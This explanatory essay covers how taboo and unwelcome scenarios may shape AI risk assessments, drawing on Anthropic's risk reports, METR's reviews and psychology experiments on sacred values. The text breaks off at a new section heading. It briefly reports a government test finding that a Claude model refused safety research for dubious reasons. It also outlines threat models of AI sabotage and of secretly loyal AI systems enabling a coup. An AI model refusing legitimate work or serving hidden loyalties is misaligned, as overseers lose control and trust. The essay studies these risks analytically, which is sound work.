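# Taboo Scenarios and Motivated Reasoning in AI Risk Assessment

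## What makes an AI future taboo, unwelcome or merely unlikely?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of the harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the precautions against it are good enough. Assessors cannot analyse every possible future, so they leave some out, mostly for sensible reasons, such as a future being far-fetched or too mild to matter. But people also avoid a possibility because thinking about it offends a value they hold sacred, or because they would lose something if it turned out to be true. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades, mostly outside AI. It is harder to establish how far these habits shape what AI companies, safety researchers and governments examine, since a written assessment looks the same whether a future was left out from discomfort or from good judgement.

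### Who assesses the risks

Companies write the most detailed assessments, because only they have full access to their own models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. It covers four kinds of catastrophe: sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and what safeguards it has, and then rates the risk in words. In August the company raised its rating for misaligned AI (AI that acts on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

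Independent researchers check this work or do their own. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, reviewed one section of the February report. Government institutes also test models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in safety research. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists what signatories must give the EU's AI Office, including a report on each model before it goes on the market.

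All of these assessors list risks before they analyse them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During identification, assessors write down what could go wrong. They then estimate likelihood and severity, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it is not. Under the EU code, signatories also identify the risks and write scenarios for each before they analyse anything. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat the whole cycle until every identified risk is acceptable. Because the cycle covers only identified risks, a scenario that nobody wrote down gets no estimate and no safeguard.

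### Outcomes that have never occurred

In older fields, the list of possible harms comes largely from records, such as accident investigations in aviation and claims files in insurance. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how it harms patients and how to test for it, but not how often the drug causes it.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain with a standard insurance model why frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is different. The total loss over some period is

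X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of harmful events in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. An insurer who expects two storms a decade, at an average of $50 million each, expects to pay out $100 million. To use the formula at all, the insurer has to know what sort of event to count and roughly what one costs. The economist Frank Knight gave his name to the case in which people can list the events but cannot put probabilities on them. With frontier AI, Carpenter and colleagues argue, people cannot even complete the list. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones.

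Carpenter and colleagues propose writing detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened and having underwriters price them. They sort all possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. US law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. The 2024 exercise specified a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. The insurers did not choose that scenario, whereas an AI company writing its own risk report usually chooses the scenarios itself.

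That choice matters because leaving an event out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Anthropic gives its criteria in an appendix to the February report. It favours threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, threats in which AI plays a clear part, and threats that pass a "sanity check" against history. It also gives weight to dangers that would come with little early warning. Under the history check, Anthropic ranks attacks lower if they have been rare or limited in the past, unless it sees specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is a reasonable way to filter out fantasy, but it also brings back the Lucretius problem, and how much that matters depends on how generously the company applies the exception.

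Outsiders dispute the results for nearly opposite reasons. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out a route to danger that the company's argument had missed, in which AI speeds up AI research enormously while humans still set its direction, well before full automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects to the August edition's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. That edition lists eight pathways by which misaligned AI could cause catastrophe, and Mowshowitz replies that addressing these is poor evidence about dangers nobody has thought of. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds scenarios that nobody can prove or disprove, but very little on the power of the large technology companies. There is no record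 of past events to settle such arguments, so the list reflects the judgement of whoever drew it up, and possibly their preferences.

### Terms

Much of the vocabulary for those preferences comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose experiments tested how people react when someone puts a price on what they hold sacred. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) treats a sacred value as one that a moral community will not compare with ordinary goods.

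| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred value | A value that a community treats as infinitely important, so that weighing it against ordinary goods is itself wrong | Villagers refuse to name any price for their ancestors' burial ground. |
| Taboo trade-off | A choice that sets a sacred value against an ordinary one | A minister closes a mountain rescue service because each life it saves costs too much. |
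| Tragic trade-off | A choice between two sacred values | A surgeon has one donor liver and two dying patients. |
| Motivated reasoning | Judging evidence in a way that is bent towards a conclusion one wants to reach | A smoker hunts for flaws in a study that links cigarettes to cancer and accepts at a glance a study that finds no link. |
| Taboo scenario | A possible future that people are penalised for analysing, whatever its probability | A church disciplines a member for asking what it would do if its founding text proved a forgery. |
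| Unwelcome scenario | A possible future whose acceptance would be costly to the assessor, whether or not it is taboo | A mine owner reads a survey in which the seam runs out in two years. |

Whether a scenario is taboo or unwelcome is separate from how likely it is. A scenario can also be unwelcome without being taboo. If a survey predicts that a mine will run out, the owner has every reason to hope it is wrong, but the prediction may well be right, and the owner's engineers can discuss it freely. With a taboo scenario, people are penalized for raising the question, even if the answer turns out to be reassuring.

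### Four reasons for a missing scenario

Suppose a company publishes a risk report that doesn't discuss its own leaders misusing its AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by researchers outside the AI companies, describes step by step how this could happen. A chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey only the chief executive, then orders those systems to build a next generation secretly loyal to the same person. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems are running military hardware and can stage a coup. Forethought considers leaders inside AI projects a greater danger here than government officials or foreign adversaries. The company's assessors could still have overlooked the scenario, since very few people are working to reduce the risk, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. But if someone at the company did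 think of it, four explanations for the omission remain.

The assessors may have judged the scenario **improbable**. Ideally, they would then have written down their reasoning and a standard that they also apply to other scenarios. Anthropic's handling of nuclear and radiological weapons is a fair model. A footnote in its February analysis explains that the company left them out because access to materials is the bottleneck, whereas knowledge can do more to speed up work on chemical and biological weapons. Readers can check and dispute that argument. For misuse by leaders, the equivalent would be a paragraph on the controls that make it implausible. Improbability is a weaker explanation if the company analyses other scenarios that it considers no more likely. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" but still gave it a section because the stakes were so high. To justify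 leaving out a severe scenario, a company that works this way would have to show that it is far less likely still, or much less harmful than Forethought supposes.

They may have judged it **dangerous to publicise**. True information can make harm easier (an information hazard), and a precise account of how an executive could get past the company's controls might serve as instructions. In that case, the missing text should exist, and someone outside the company should have seen it. Anthropic withheld an entire appendix of the February report on public safety grounds and labelled the omission. It also let METR read five passages that it had cut from the public version of an earlier report. EU signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary. If the confidential copy has no passage on leaders either, the omission was not made to keep dangerous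 details secret. That reason also couldn't justify leaving out the general idea, which Forethought has published online.

Accepting the scenario may be **against the assessor's interests**, because the scenario is about the people who approve the report. To take it seriously, they might have to accept activity logs that the chief executive cannot switch off, outsiders with a right to inspect, and difficult conversations with investors. The passage can be left out without any ban or punishment if each person involved finds the case for including it a little unconvincing. The sign of this is a double standard of evidence, and METR found something similar in another part of the February assessment. Anthropic had asked 16 staff members whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five gave answers other than "unlikely". The company asked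 those five, but not the others, to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR warned that follow-ups of this kind can push answers towards low risk. It also wrote that it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The check was lopsided, but the episode doesn't establish the motive, since both motivated reasoning and a hurried team acting in good faith would produce such a check.

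A company may also narrow its scope where the full scope would be expensive. Anthropic's log of policy changes records that in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard, having previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard concerns the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), not an executive's abuse of power, though both involve insiders. Anthropic announced the change publicly, and in the February report it wrote that stopping such insiders would take more security investment than it had yet achieved. These disclosures suggest that it was not trying to hide the problem, though a critic could call the change convenient.

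Finally, raising the scenario may be **punished**. Staff may think of it, and even find it likely, but keep quiet because colleagues would take it as an accusation against the founders. Only this explanation makes the scenario taboo in the strict sense. Evidence for it would include drafts returned with the passage removed, researchers who stop getting invited to meetings, and anonymous answers that differ from signed ones. A formal policy against retaliation is only modest evidence against it. Anthropic has such a policy, which it expanded in February 2026, but it is for employees who want to report or ask about breaches of the company's safety policy, and someone who proposes an unpopular scenario has no breach to report.

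Anthropic's documents show that it can be hard to tell whether a scenario is taboo. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". It would be strange to publish that if the idea of a CEO as a threat were forbidden there. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. It also applies only to AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and in February the company judged that its models had not reached that point. The February report's example of a dangerous shift of power from automated research is an authoritarian regime taking the lead in AI. A reader might suspect avoidance from that passage alone, but probably not from the July policy.

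When a risk assessment leaves out a scenario, the omission alone does not show why. The scenario may have been taboo, unwelcome, judged unlikely, or withheld as an information hazard, and all four explanations predict the same omission. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than the second, so a reader who notices the omission should believe roughly what they believed before about its cause. The explanations can also operate together, and one can hide another. Someone who fears colleagues' reactions may cite information hazards instead, because that reason is more respectable to put in writing. An executive who would hate the conclusion may sincerely judge it improbable.

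## What happens when people consider a forbidden question?

It is hard to see from outside a company whether colleagues punish someone for raising a scenario. Psychologists can study this reaction more directly by describing a person who considers a forbidden question and asking others what they think of that person. Tetlock and colleagues reported five experiments of this kind, on markets in votes and adoption rights, a liver transplant, insurance premiums and the life of Jesus. None concerned AI or professional risk assessment, but they show how people come to treat a thought as an offence.

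Most theories of judgement at the time treated people as amateur scientists, who want accurate beliefs, or amateur economists, who want the best available deal. Both should welcome a relevant question. Tetlock and colleagues added the amateur theologian, who tries to keep sacred values free of contamination. A believer may feel a duty not to think about something, even though a scientist would consider that refusal a failing. Sacred values can also be secular. The paper's examples include racial equality and, among radical libertarians, individual autonomy.

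### The sacred-value-protection model

Tetlock and colleagues' sacred-value-protection model starts with a thought that treats something sacred as ordinary. The thought may be a taboo trade-off, such as putting a price on a child. It may be a forbidden base rate, a statistic about a group that any good statistician would include in the calculation but that a community considers offensive to use. Or it may be a heretical counterfactual, a "what if" that offends because it implies that one of the community's core beliefs could easily have been false.

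On this account, such thoughts do damage before anyone acts on them. Philosophers call two values constitutively incommensurable when comparing them undermines one of them. Tetlock and colleagues sum this up as "To compare is to destroy." For example, parents who work out a fair price for their daughter have already failed as parents, even if they decide not to sell her.

Observers respond with moral outrage. They think badly of the person's character, feel anger or contempt, and want to see the person punished. They may also turn on anyone who lets the offender off. People who have had the thought themselves engage in moral cleansing, reaffirming their values by, for example, volunteering for a cause. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that even a thought briefly entertained and then rejected would make people feel a need to make amends, whereas in the older theory of cognitive dissonance,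 people usually have to act against their principles first. They also predicted that the longer the thought lasts, the worse the contamination.

This last prediction matters a great deal for risk assessment because the work consists largely of thinking about unpleasant things for a long time. If the prediction is right, an analyst who spends six months on a repugnant scenario before rejecting it will look worse to colleagues than one who rejects it in an afternoon.

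### Why a price offends

The model doesn't specify what people hold sacred. The psychologist Alan Fiske had already sorted social relationships into four kinds, and Fiske and Tetlock (1997) used these kinds in *Taboo Trade-offs* to explain why putting a price on something can be insulting.

In communal sharing, which governs most close families, people give what others need and keep no accounts. They distinguish only between members and outsiders. In authority ranking, as in an army, everyone knows who stands above whom, but not by how much. In equality matching, as in a car pool, people count turns and favours and try to stay even. People use ratios only in market pricing, where ratios let them compare quite different things on a single scale.

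A price is a ratio, so it has no proper meaning in relationships that aren't based on market pricing, and proposing one there suggests that the speaker has misunderstood the relationship. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a mother who will nurse her sick child only if the child signs a contract to repay her at $30 an hour, with interest, from the age of 21. They also imagine a recruit who offers to salute the drill sergeant in return for less shouting, and a newcomer to a car pool who proposes to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth because she owns a Mercedes. People make similar calculations without embarrassment when choosing a car to buy, where market pricing applies.

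Fiske and Tetlock expect people to be most offended when somebody puts a market price on something communal, such as a kidney, sex or a child. Direction also matters, since people may buy a birthday present but shouldn't sell one they received. The boundaries differ between cultures too. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours will help build a house in exchange for beer or food and the same help later, but an offer of wages would insult them.

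Much of this is hypothesis, backed by vivid examples and pilot data. It also explains reactions to trade-offs better than reactions to other forbidden thoughts. A racial statistic or a "what if" about scripture involves no trade-off, so Tetlock and colleagues had to explain the offence differently, as an attack on the way people apply a value such as equality or divine authority.

### Votes, kidneys and adoption rights

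For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. They selected those with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students rated five ordinary purchases, such as food and a house, and nine taboo ones, including votes, organs for transplant, adoption rights for orphans and someone to serve the buyer's prison sentence.

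On a 7-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo sales and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The libertarians hardly minded the taboo sales. The socialists disliked even some ordinary purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers. Students who felt more outrage were more willing to condemn a student representative who merely declined to block funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. The political differences are a reason not to assume that all safety researchers or officials find the same AI futures offensive.

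To measure moral cleansing, the researchers asked the students how willing they were to campaign against a ballot measure, invented for the study, that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before rating the sales and half afterwards. Among liberals, willingness averaged 4.35 for those who answered before and 5.68 for those who answered afterwards. Among conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to the libertarians, who liked the idea of a market, or to the socialists, who strongly opposed it from the start.

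These students had only read a list, so the result seems to be good evidence that contemplating a taboo idea is enough to make people feel contaminated. But the list may also have alerted them to a threat. Someone who has just read about markets in orphans and votes might conclude that such ideas are gaining ground and that the campaign needs help. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this practical motive could explain the result as well as a feeling of contamination could.

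### The hospital director

In the transplant experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, the director of health care management at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy who will die without it, or on better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic versions, there is only one liver, and Robert has to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and decides only after much time and thought. The versions also differ in whether he saves Johnny.

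Participants rated the decision on several scales, such as good to bad and moral to immoral, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of outrage. Participants also said whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment, and whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision.

When Robert had to choose between Johnny and money (the taboo stories), participants were more outraged if he decided slowly (an average of 4.48) than if he decided quickly (3.23). When he had to choose between two boys (the tragic stories), they were more outraged if he decided quickly (4.37) than if he decided slowly (3.18). Participants apparently took hesitation between two children as respect for the gravity of the choice, but hesitation over money as a sign that something was wrong with him. The table gives the averages for each version, on scales from 1 to 7.

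| Robert's decision | Outrage if quick | Outrage if slow | Wish to punish if quick | Wish to punish if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| Johnny or money: spends the money elsewhere | 5.14 | 5.71 | 3.35 | 4.13 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 1.92 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 2.24 |

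Thinking slowly about the money counted against Robert mostly when he made the approved choice, which was to save Johnny. In that case, it raised outrage by almost two points. When he spent the money elsewhere, it raised outrage by about half a point, which was not statistically significant, although the wish to punish him did rise significantly.

This is discouraging for risk assessment because it suggests that an analyst can't entirely undo the offence by rejecting the scenario in the end. But people held Robert's hesitation against him much less than a wrong decision. Even when he hesitated for a long time before saving Johnny, he scored below the midpoint of the outrage scale, and far lower than when he chose the money.

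Participants also said how willing they would be to help a campaign for organ donation. Willingness averaged 4.88 after a taboo story and 4.06 after a tragic one, and it reached 5.33 when Robert thought about the money for a long time. Every version of the story mentions the shortage of donors, so the shortage alone can't explain the difference.

One weakness of the experiment is that the slow Robert also found the decision very difficult. Participants may have objected to the difficulty rather than to his slowness, since a director who struggles to choose between a child's life and staff salaries must have found the salaries tempting. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) develop a similar explanation in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, arguing that observers infer from a quick decision that one motive was much stronger than its rival, and from a slow one that the two were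 nearly balanced.

They tested this on 553 students with a story that comes close to a taboo trade-off. Pamela, a mother who struggles to support two children, works for a wealthy man whose interest in her son makes her suspicious. He offers to adopt the boy and triple her salary. Depending on the version, she accepts or refuses after either three seconds or three days, and the story doesn't mention how hard she found the decision. Students thought slightly better of her for refusing at once than for refusing after three days, but the difference was marginal (p = 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven). They judged her more harshly for accepting quickly than for accepting after three days.

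People judged quick acceptance more harshly, which goes against the sacred-value-protection model's prediction that longer contemplation makes any decision look worse. Their judgment makes sense if people care about motives, because three days of hesitation suggest that Pamela wanted to protect her son. Critcher and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simpler experiment, in which 119 students and local residents judged two men who each found a wallet full of cash and either handed it in or kept it. So quick decisions can make a person look better or worse even when the choice doesn't involve trading something sacred for money.

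Both accounts imply that hesitating before rejecting a forbidden option counts against a person. They differ over whether considering the option is itself the offence or only evidence of a bad motive, and the difference could matter a lot for an analyst. An innocent explanation for the time spent, such as an assignment from a manager, might satisfy observers who are looking for a motive, but it should help much less if the thinking itself is the offence.

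### Statistics that people would not use

In their first insurance study, Tetlock and colleagues gave 199 undergraduates a story about Dave Johnson, an executive who must decide whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fires or break-ins damage 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and damage less than 1% in the other three. Some students also read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% White. The researchers later added a version in which the high-risk towns were mostly White.

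The racial detail mattered most to students who had scored as liberal on a questionnaire about race. When the high-risk towns were Black, their agreement that Johnson should charge the same price everywhere averaged 6.60 on a 9-point scale, compared with 4.94 for the next highest group, moderates who had read the same version. The liberals were also the angriest when Johnson refused to insure those towns at all, averaging 44.6 on a scale from 7 to 63, though the difference between them and the next group (35.7) was only borderline significant. Conservatives gave similar answers whether the high-risk towns were Black or White, so there was no sign in this study that they were using the statistics as a pretext for discrimination.

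The liberals agreed more than the others that the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and that unequal prices would be wrong even if they made more money. But they were no more likely than the others to dispute the figures or to claim that equal prices would pay off in the long run, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to use every available excuse to ignore the figures. Someone who reasons like these liberals about an AI risk could still give an honest probability for a taboo scenario, if somebody persuaded them to write it down.

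Such a refusal is not necessarily a mistake. American courts often exclude evidence that would make verdicts more accurate, because they value fair procedure more than accuracy. The liberal students could defend their refusal in a similar way, since they did not want to add to the burdens of people who had already suffered discrimination.

In the next experiment, 330 participants played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. They saw the chance of fire damage in three kinds of neighbourhood (1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 100 a year) and the premium that would earn a fair profit in each ($100, $200 and $1,000). They could charge by neighbourhood or use a flat rate of $430. Each participant set a price for a homeowner from the riskiest area. Some then learned that this area was 70% Black and the safest 10%, and got a chance to change their price.

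Among those who learned the racial make-up, 27 of 52 liberals lowered the price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The average cut was $190 among liberals and $22 among everyone else. Eleven people raised their price, nine of them conservatives. There was therefore some evidence of bias against Black customers here, though only from a small minority.

The liberals also showed more moral cleansing. Their interest in a rally for racial equality and in events such as an African American art show averaged 13.8 on a combined scale from 2 to 18, compared with 10.6 among liberals who never learned of the racial link. But they were also more eager to help find a missing student, which has nothing to do with race. The model does not easily explain this, because cleansing is supposed to repair the particular value under attack. The result fits better with self-affirmation,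 a rival theory in which almost any good deed can restore a damaged self-image.

The insurance experiment produced the strongest cleansing effect of these studies. The effect accounted for 21% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 7% in the transplant study and 8% in the study of taboo sales. Participants in the insurance experiment had acted on forbidden ideas, if only in a role play, whereas the others had only read about them. Acting on a forbidden thought seems to trigger more cleansing than just thinking it, though thinking it may be enough to trigger some.

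### Changing the life of Jesus

The experiment on heretical counterfactuals is the closest to scenario analysis, because participants had to imagine a different course of events and trace its consequences. Some of the 225 undergraduates considered "what ifs" about the life of Jesus. They considered whether Jesus would have had a very different personality if Joseph had not believed that Mary conceived through the Holy Ghost, and Jesus had grown up without a father. They also considered whether Jesus would have escaped death on the cross if Pilate had stuck to his first opinion and refused to order the crucifixion. Other students considered secular cases with the same causal logic, such as a child whose father leaves home or a judge who finds no fault in a defendant.

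The students rated how easily they could imagine each premise and whether the conclusion followed from it. The researchers combined the two ratings into a 9-point measure of resistance. On the biblical cases, students with strongly fundamentalist Christian beliefs averaged 7.4, while those with moderately fundamentalist beliefs averaged 5.4. The students' level of fundamentalism made no difference on the secular cases.

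They also gave their opinion of an author who endorsed the claims. Among the fundamentalists, outrage averaged 5.40 for the biblical claims and 3.31 for the secular ones. After considering the biblical claims, they were more disgusted, more inclined to avoid the author, and more likely to say they would increase their support for religious causes in the coming year.

Resistance to the question would not by itself show that it was taboo. People who believe that God planned the crucifixion have a reason to think that Pilate could not have prevented it. One participant explained that God "foresaw and foreclosed these possibilities". But people who merely find an idea implausible don't usually shun the person who raised it or reaffirm their own beliefs, so the fundamentalists' outrage and cleansing are much harder to explain as a judgement about plausibility. The same test could help with a disputed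 AI scenario. Colleagues who call it impossible may simply believe that it is, but if they also want to avoid the person who proposed it, their doubts about the scenario don't fully explain their reaction.

The secular questions were mostly generalisations about typical people, whereas the biblical ones concerned particular events, which may be harder to imagine differently. But students with weaker religious beliefs faced the same questions and resisted less, so this mismatch between the questions can't account for the whole result.

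### How reliable are the findings?

Tetlock and colleagues considered whether moral outrage and moral cleansing are substitutes, so that people who have already distanced themselves from a forbidden thought feel less need to do so again. This prediction failed in two tests. Insurance agents who could correct their prices immediately showed as much cleansing as those who had to wait, and fundamentalists who had already condemned the author showed no less cleansing than those who hadn't.

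After seeing the results, the researchers proposed that participants used every response available because outrage and cleansing required no sacrifice and the offences were blatant. This may be right, but the experiments did not test it. The model allows people either to substitute one response for another or to combine them, so neither result could have counted heavily against it.

The measures also call for caution because participants only circled numbers on a questionnaire, and some may have chosen answers that made them look good. The studies did not observe anyone volunteering for a campaign, marching at a rally or ending a friendship. Most of the known participants were American undergraduates in the 1990s, and the claim that libertarians tolerate markets in adoption rights is based on 12 people.

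There appears to be no direct replication of any of the five experiments. Replications in general are "very rare", according to Feldman in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*. But when a large project published in 2015 repeated 100 psychology studies, it reproduced the original effect in only 39, and the effects averaged half their original size, according to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog. The basic reaction of outrage deserves the most confidence, because it appeared in four experiments on very different subjects. The penalty for long deliberation is less certain, because it comes from the transplant study alone, and Critcher and colleagues' story about Pamela supports only part of it.

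### From students to risk analysts

Applying these results to professional risk analysts requires several further assumptions. One is that the scenario touches something the analysts themselves hold sacred. In the 2026 dispute over handover (people deliberately giving AI systems authority over the direction of society), the obvious candidate is human control. But a researcher who values human control only because it tends to produce good outcomes could weigh it against other things without any sense of taboo. Taboos also aren't fixed, since people object less to some taboo trade-offs when the framing changes.

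It also has to be true that the job gives little protection, and there are reasons to doubt that. Few people would think worse of the insurers who had to price the imaginary Atlanta car bomb. If observers judge motives, as Critcher and colleagues argue, professional duty is an innocent one. Fiske and Tetlock also cite studies in which politicians responsible for allocating scarce resources weighed conflicting values openly more often than those whose main role was to oppose and criticise, although this was rare overall.

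Long exposure may also matter. Many of the students seemed to dismiss the question at once by deciding that some people believe offensive things but that they didn't. A risk analyst often can't dismiss a scenario so quickly. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a taboo becomes harder to maintain when something prevents a quick dismissal, so experienced analysts might be less easily shocked than students.

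People who consider a forbidden question may still not write down what they think. Fiske and Tetlock argue that officials who have to make taboo trade-offs protect themselves by delaying the decision, passing it to someone else or describing it vaguely. They write that committees that allocate donor organs sometimes consider a patient's social status but cannot admit it in public. An AI company's analysts could likewise discuss a scenario freely among themselves and still leave it out of the report.

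Another assumption is that people's reactions on paper predict their conduct at work. The students judged strangers in a story and risked nothing by doing so. Analysts might be more forgiving of colleagues, whose intentions they know, or less forgiving because they have careers and loyalties to protect.

The experiments did not test the biggest assumption, which is that people who expect outrage avoid the question. Tetlock and colleagues showed participants the forbidden material and measured their responses, but no participant had to decide whether to put it on a list in the first place. The closest they came was asking students in the first study whether they would want to end a conversation about taboo sales. An analyst who expects a hostile reaction might drop a scenario, study it privately or raise it anyway, and these experiments can't show which is most common.

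## How firm are sacred values?

People who call a value absolute often make exceptions when asked about particular cases. If AI researchers and officials do the same, a group that refuses to discuss a scenario might agree to discuss it if asked differently. But the evidence comes from two very different kinds of study. Students and internet volunteers who answered questions about forests and wheat made exceptions fairly often. Israelis and Palestinians with absolute views about their own land did not make exceptions in return for money, and they were angrier about a peace deal when it included money.

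### Protected values

The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term protected value for a value that a person says should not be traded for any amount of something else. Protected values belong to individuals, whereas Tetlock's sacred values belong to a community. Researchers can detect a protected value with a single question. A typical one asks whether cutting down an old-growth forest is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or unacceptable no matter how great they are.

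Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values are rules about actions rather than judgements of outcomes. If so, people who hold them would be indifferent to quantity, so that felling a large forest is no worse to them than felling a small one. They would care about who does the harm. Someone with a protected value for forests would refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase did not affect any trees. People would also see the rule as a moral obligation, get angry when someone suggests a trade-off, and persuade themselves that no trade-off is needed. In five studies, each of these features was associated with an unwillingness to trade.

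The indifference to quantity seems to depend on how researchers measure preferences. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, reproduced it with one method but found with another that people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than other people.

Taken literally, a protected value has infinite weight. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the badness of a risk is its probability multiplied by the badness of the outcome, and for any probability p above zero,

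p × ∞ = ∞

Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify losing a species should refuse a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it as firmly as they would refuse its certain loss. Hardly anyone treats small risks this way. A person who crosses the street to collect $1,000, for example, accepts a small risk of death for money.

### Exceptions and small risks

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) ran seven experiments to test whether people hold to the protected values they express. In the first, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, who called 57% of them unacceptable whatever the benefits, which counted as a protected value. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each of these acceptable. They thought of one for 53% of their protected values, but usually kept their original answer, and gave up only about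 10% of the values.

A later experiment with 63 internet volunteers found a larger effect. Some of them had to look for exceptions to half of the items. The share of those items they protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other half went from 46% to 47%. People apparently don't look for exceptions unless someone asks them to.

Another 49 volunteers played a regulator who had to decide on a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries, for example, but it might also wipe out a wild plant. In some cases, volunteers said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then. Yet they approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

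These people may have been careless about probability, rounding one in ten million down to zero, rather than inconsistent about values. So Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one to 125 extinctions or painful dolphin deaths. Approval fell as the number rose, by about as much for protected values as for ordinary ones, which would not happen if people followed a rule that ignores quantity.

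Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They compare someone who says that nothing could justify felling a rainforest to someone who sincerely agrees that all apples are red because they haven't thought of green ones.

### Routine and tragic descriptions

According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people also often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes the routine version as one that leaves out sacred values and money and refers vaguely to "costs and benefits" and "analysis", and the tragic version as one that sets one sacred value against another. For example, people are more willing to sell their organs when they hear that it is the only way to save lives. This fits the hospital experiment, where hesitating between two children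 counted in the director's favour.

It also fits one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, in which 52 volunteers imagined being the US president and having to cut government programmes. In 66% of cases where two programmes that a volunteer had called protected competed for money, the volunteer saw nothing immoral in sacrificing either one. But volunteers were more likely to insist that such choices can always be avoided (23% of cases, compared with 12% for ordinary programmes). It seems that people can accept tragic trade-offs but would rather believe that they never arise.

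An earlier experiment by Tetlock shows that opposition can fall when people's objections are addressed. *Coping with Trade-offs* (Tetlock, 2000) discusses how people and politicians deal with conflicts between values, and the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises the experiment's results. About 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoption rights. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be other solutions. When Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every non-market method had failed, opposition fell to 60%.

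Only the last of these suppositions makes the trade tragic. The first two improve the policy, so some people may have changed their minds for practical reasons. Most respondents still said no after Tetlock had dealt with their main objections, so either they had other reasons they didn't mention, or the reasons they gave weren't why they refused.

Some people also seem to be unaffected by wording. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave participants environmental problems and described the outcomes either positively or negatively. The description strongly affected people with few protected values and did not affect people with strong ones. Tetlock studied a different kind of redescription, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a better phrase may not win over the most committed members of a group.

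### When every option does harm

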